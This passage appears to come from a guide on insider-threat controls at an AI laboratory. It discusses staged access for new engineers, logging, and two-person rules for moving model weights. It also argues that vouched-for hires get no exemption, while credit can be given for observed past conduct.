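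Newcomers may also feel that the team suspects them. They will be right if the restrictions apply only to strangers, or if colleagues from certain countries always seem to wait longest for access. The best answer is to base the restrictions on the material. If the director's access to hazardous results is also logged, and the director also needs a second person to move model weights, an engineer has little reason to take the same rules personally. It helps to explain the access plan before the offer, when the candidate can still choose a different job.

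The most serious objection is that someone who intends to steal a model can wait, behaving perfectly for a year. The team learns nothing from their clean record, because an honest person would have the same one. An outsider may also approach an honest employee long after that employee has reached the last stage of access.

Staged access limits what a thief can take during the first year, and someone acting on impulse or short of money may not be willing to wait through a year of ordinary work. A government probably would be, so the team has to guard against one with permanent controls, such as requiring two people for the most dangerous actions and continuing to review unusual access. This is why the last row of the engineer's plan still includes logging.

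### Whether people with a vouch should go through it too

Managers mostly shouldn't exempt a friend of a friend from these safeguards, though they will want to. A vouch barely changes the risk of betrayal, and the engineer charged in the OpenAI recording case had plenty of people to vouch for him. An exemption would also make the safeguards useless against anyone with good connections, who would be a natural recruit for a foreign intelligence service. Applying the safeguards to everyone also protects the person who vouched, because their friend can't ruin both their reputations in the first week.

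It can be reasonable to move faster with some people. If the manager shared a partner's unreleased results with a candidate for two years at another organisation, the manager has already seen most of what months two and three are meant to reveal, and it would be wasteful to ignore that. But candidates should get credit only for specific conduct that somebody saw, and an account from the hospital should count on the same terms as one from a well-known laboratory. If the engineer's former supervisor describes five years of careful work with patient records, including the time the journalist rang, the engineer has a better claim to skip a month than someone whose referee met them at three conferences.
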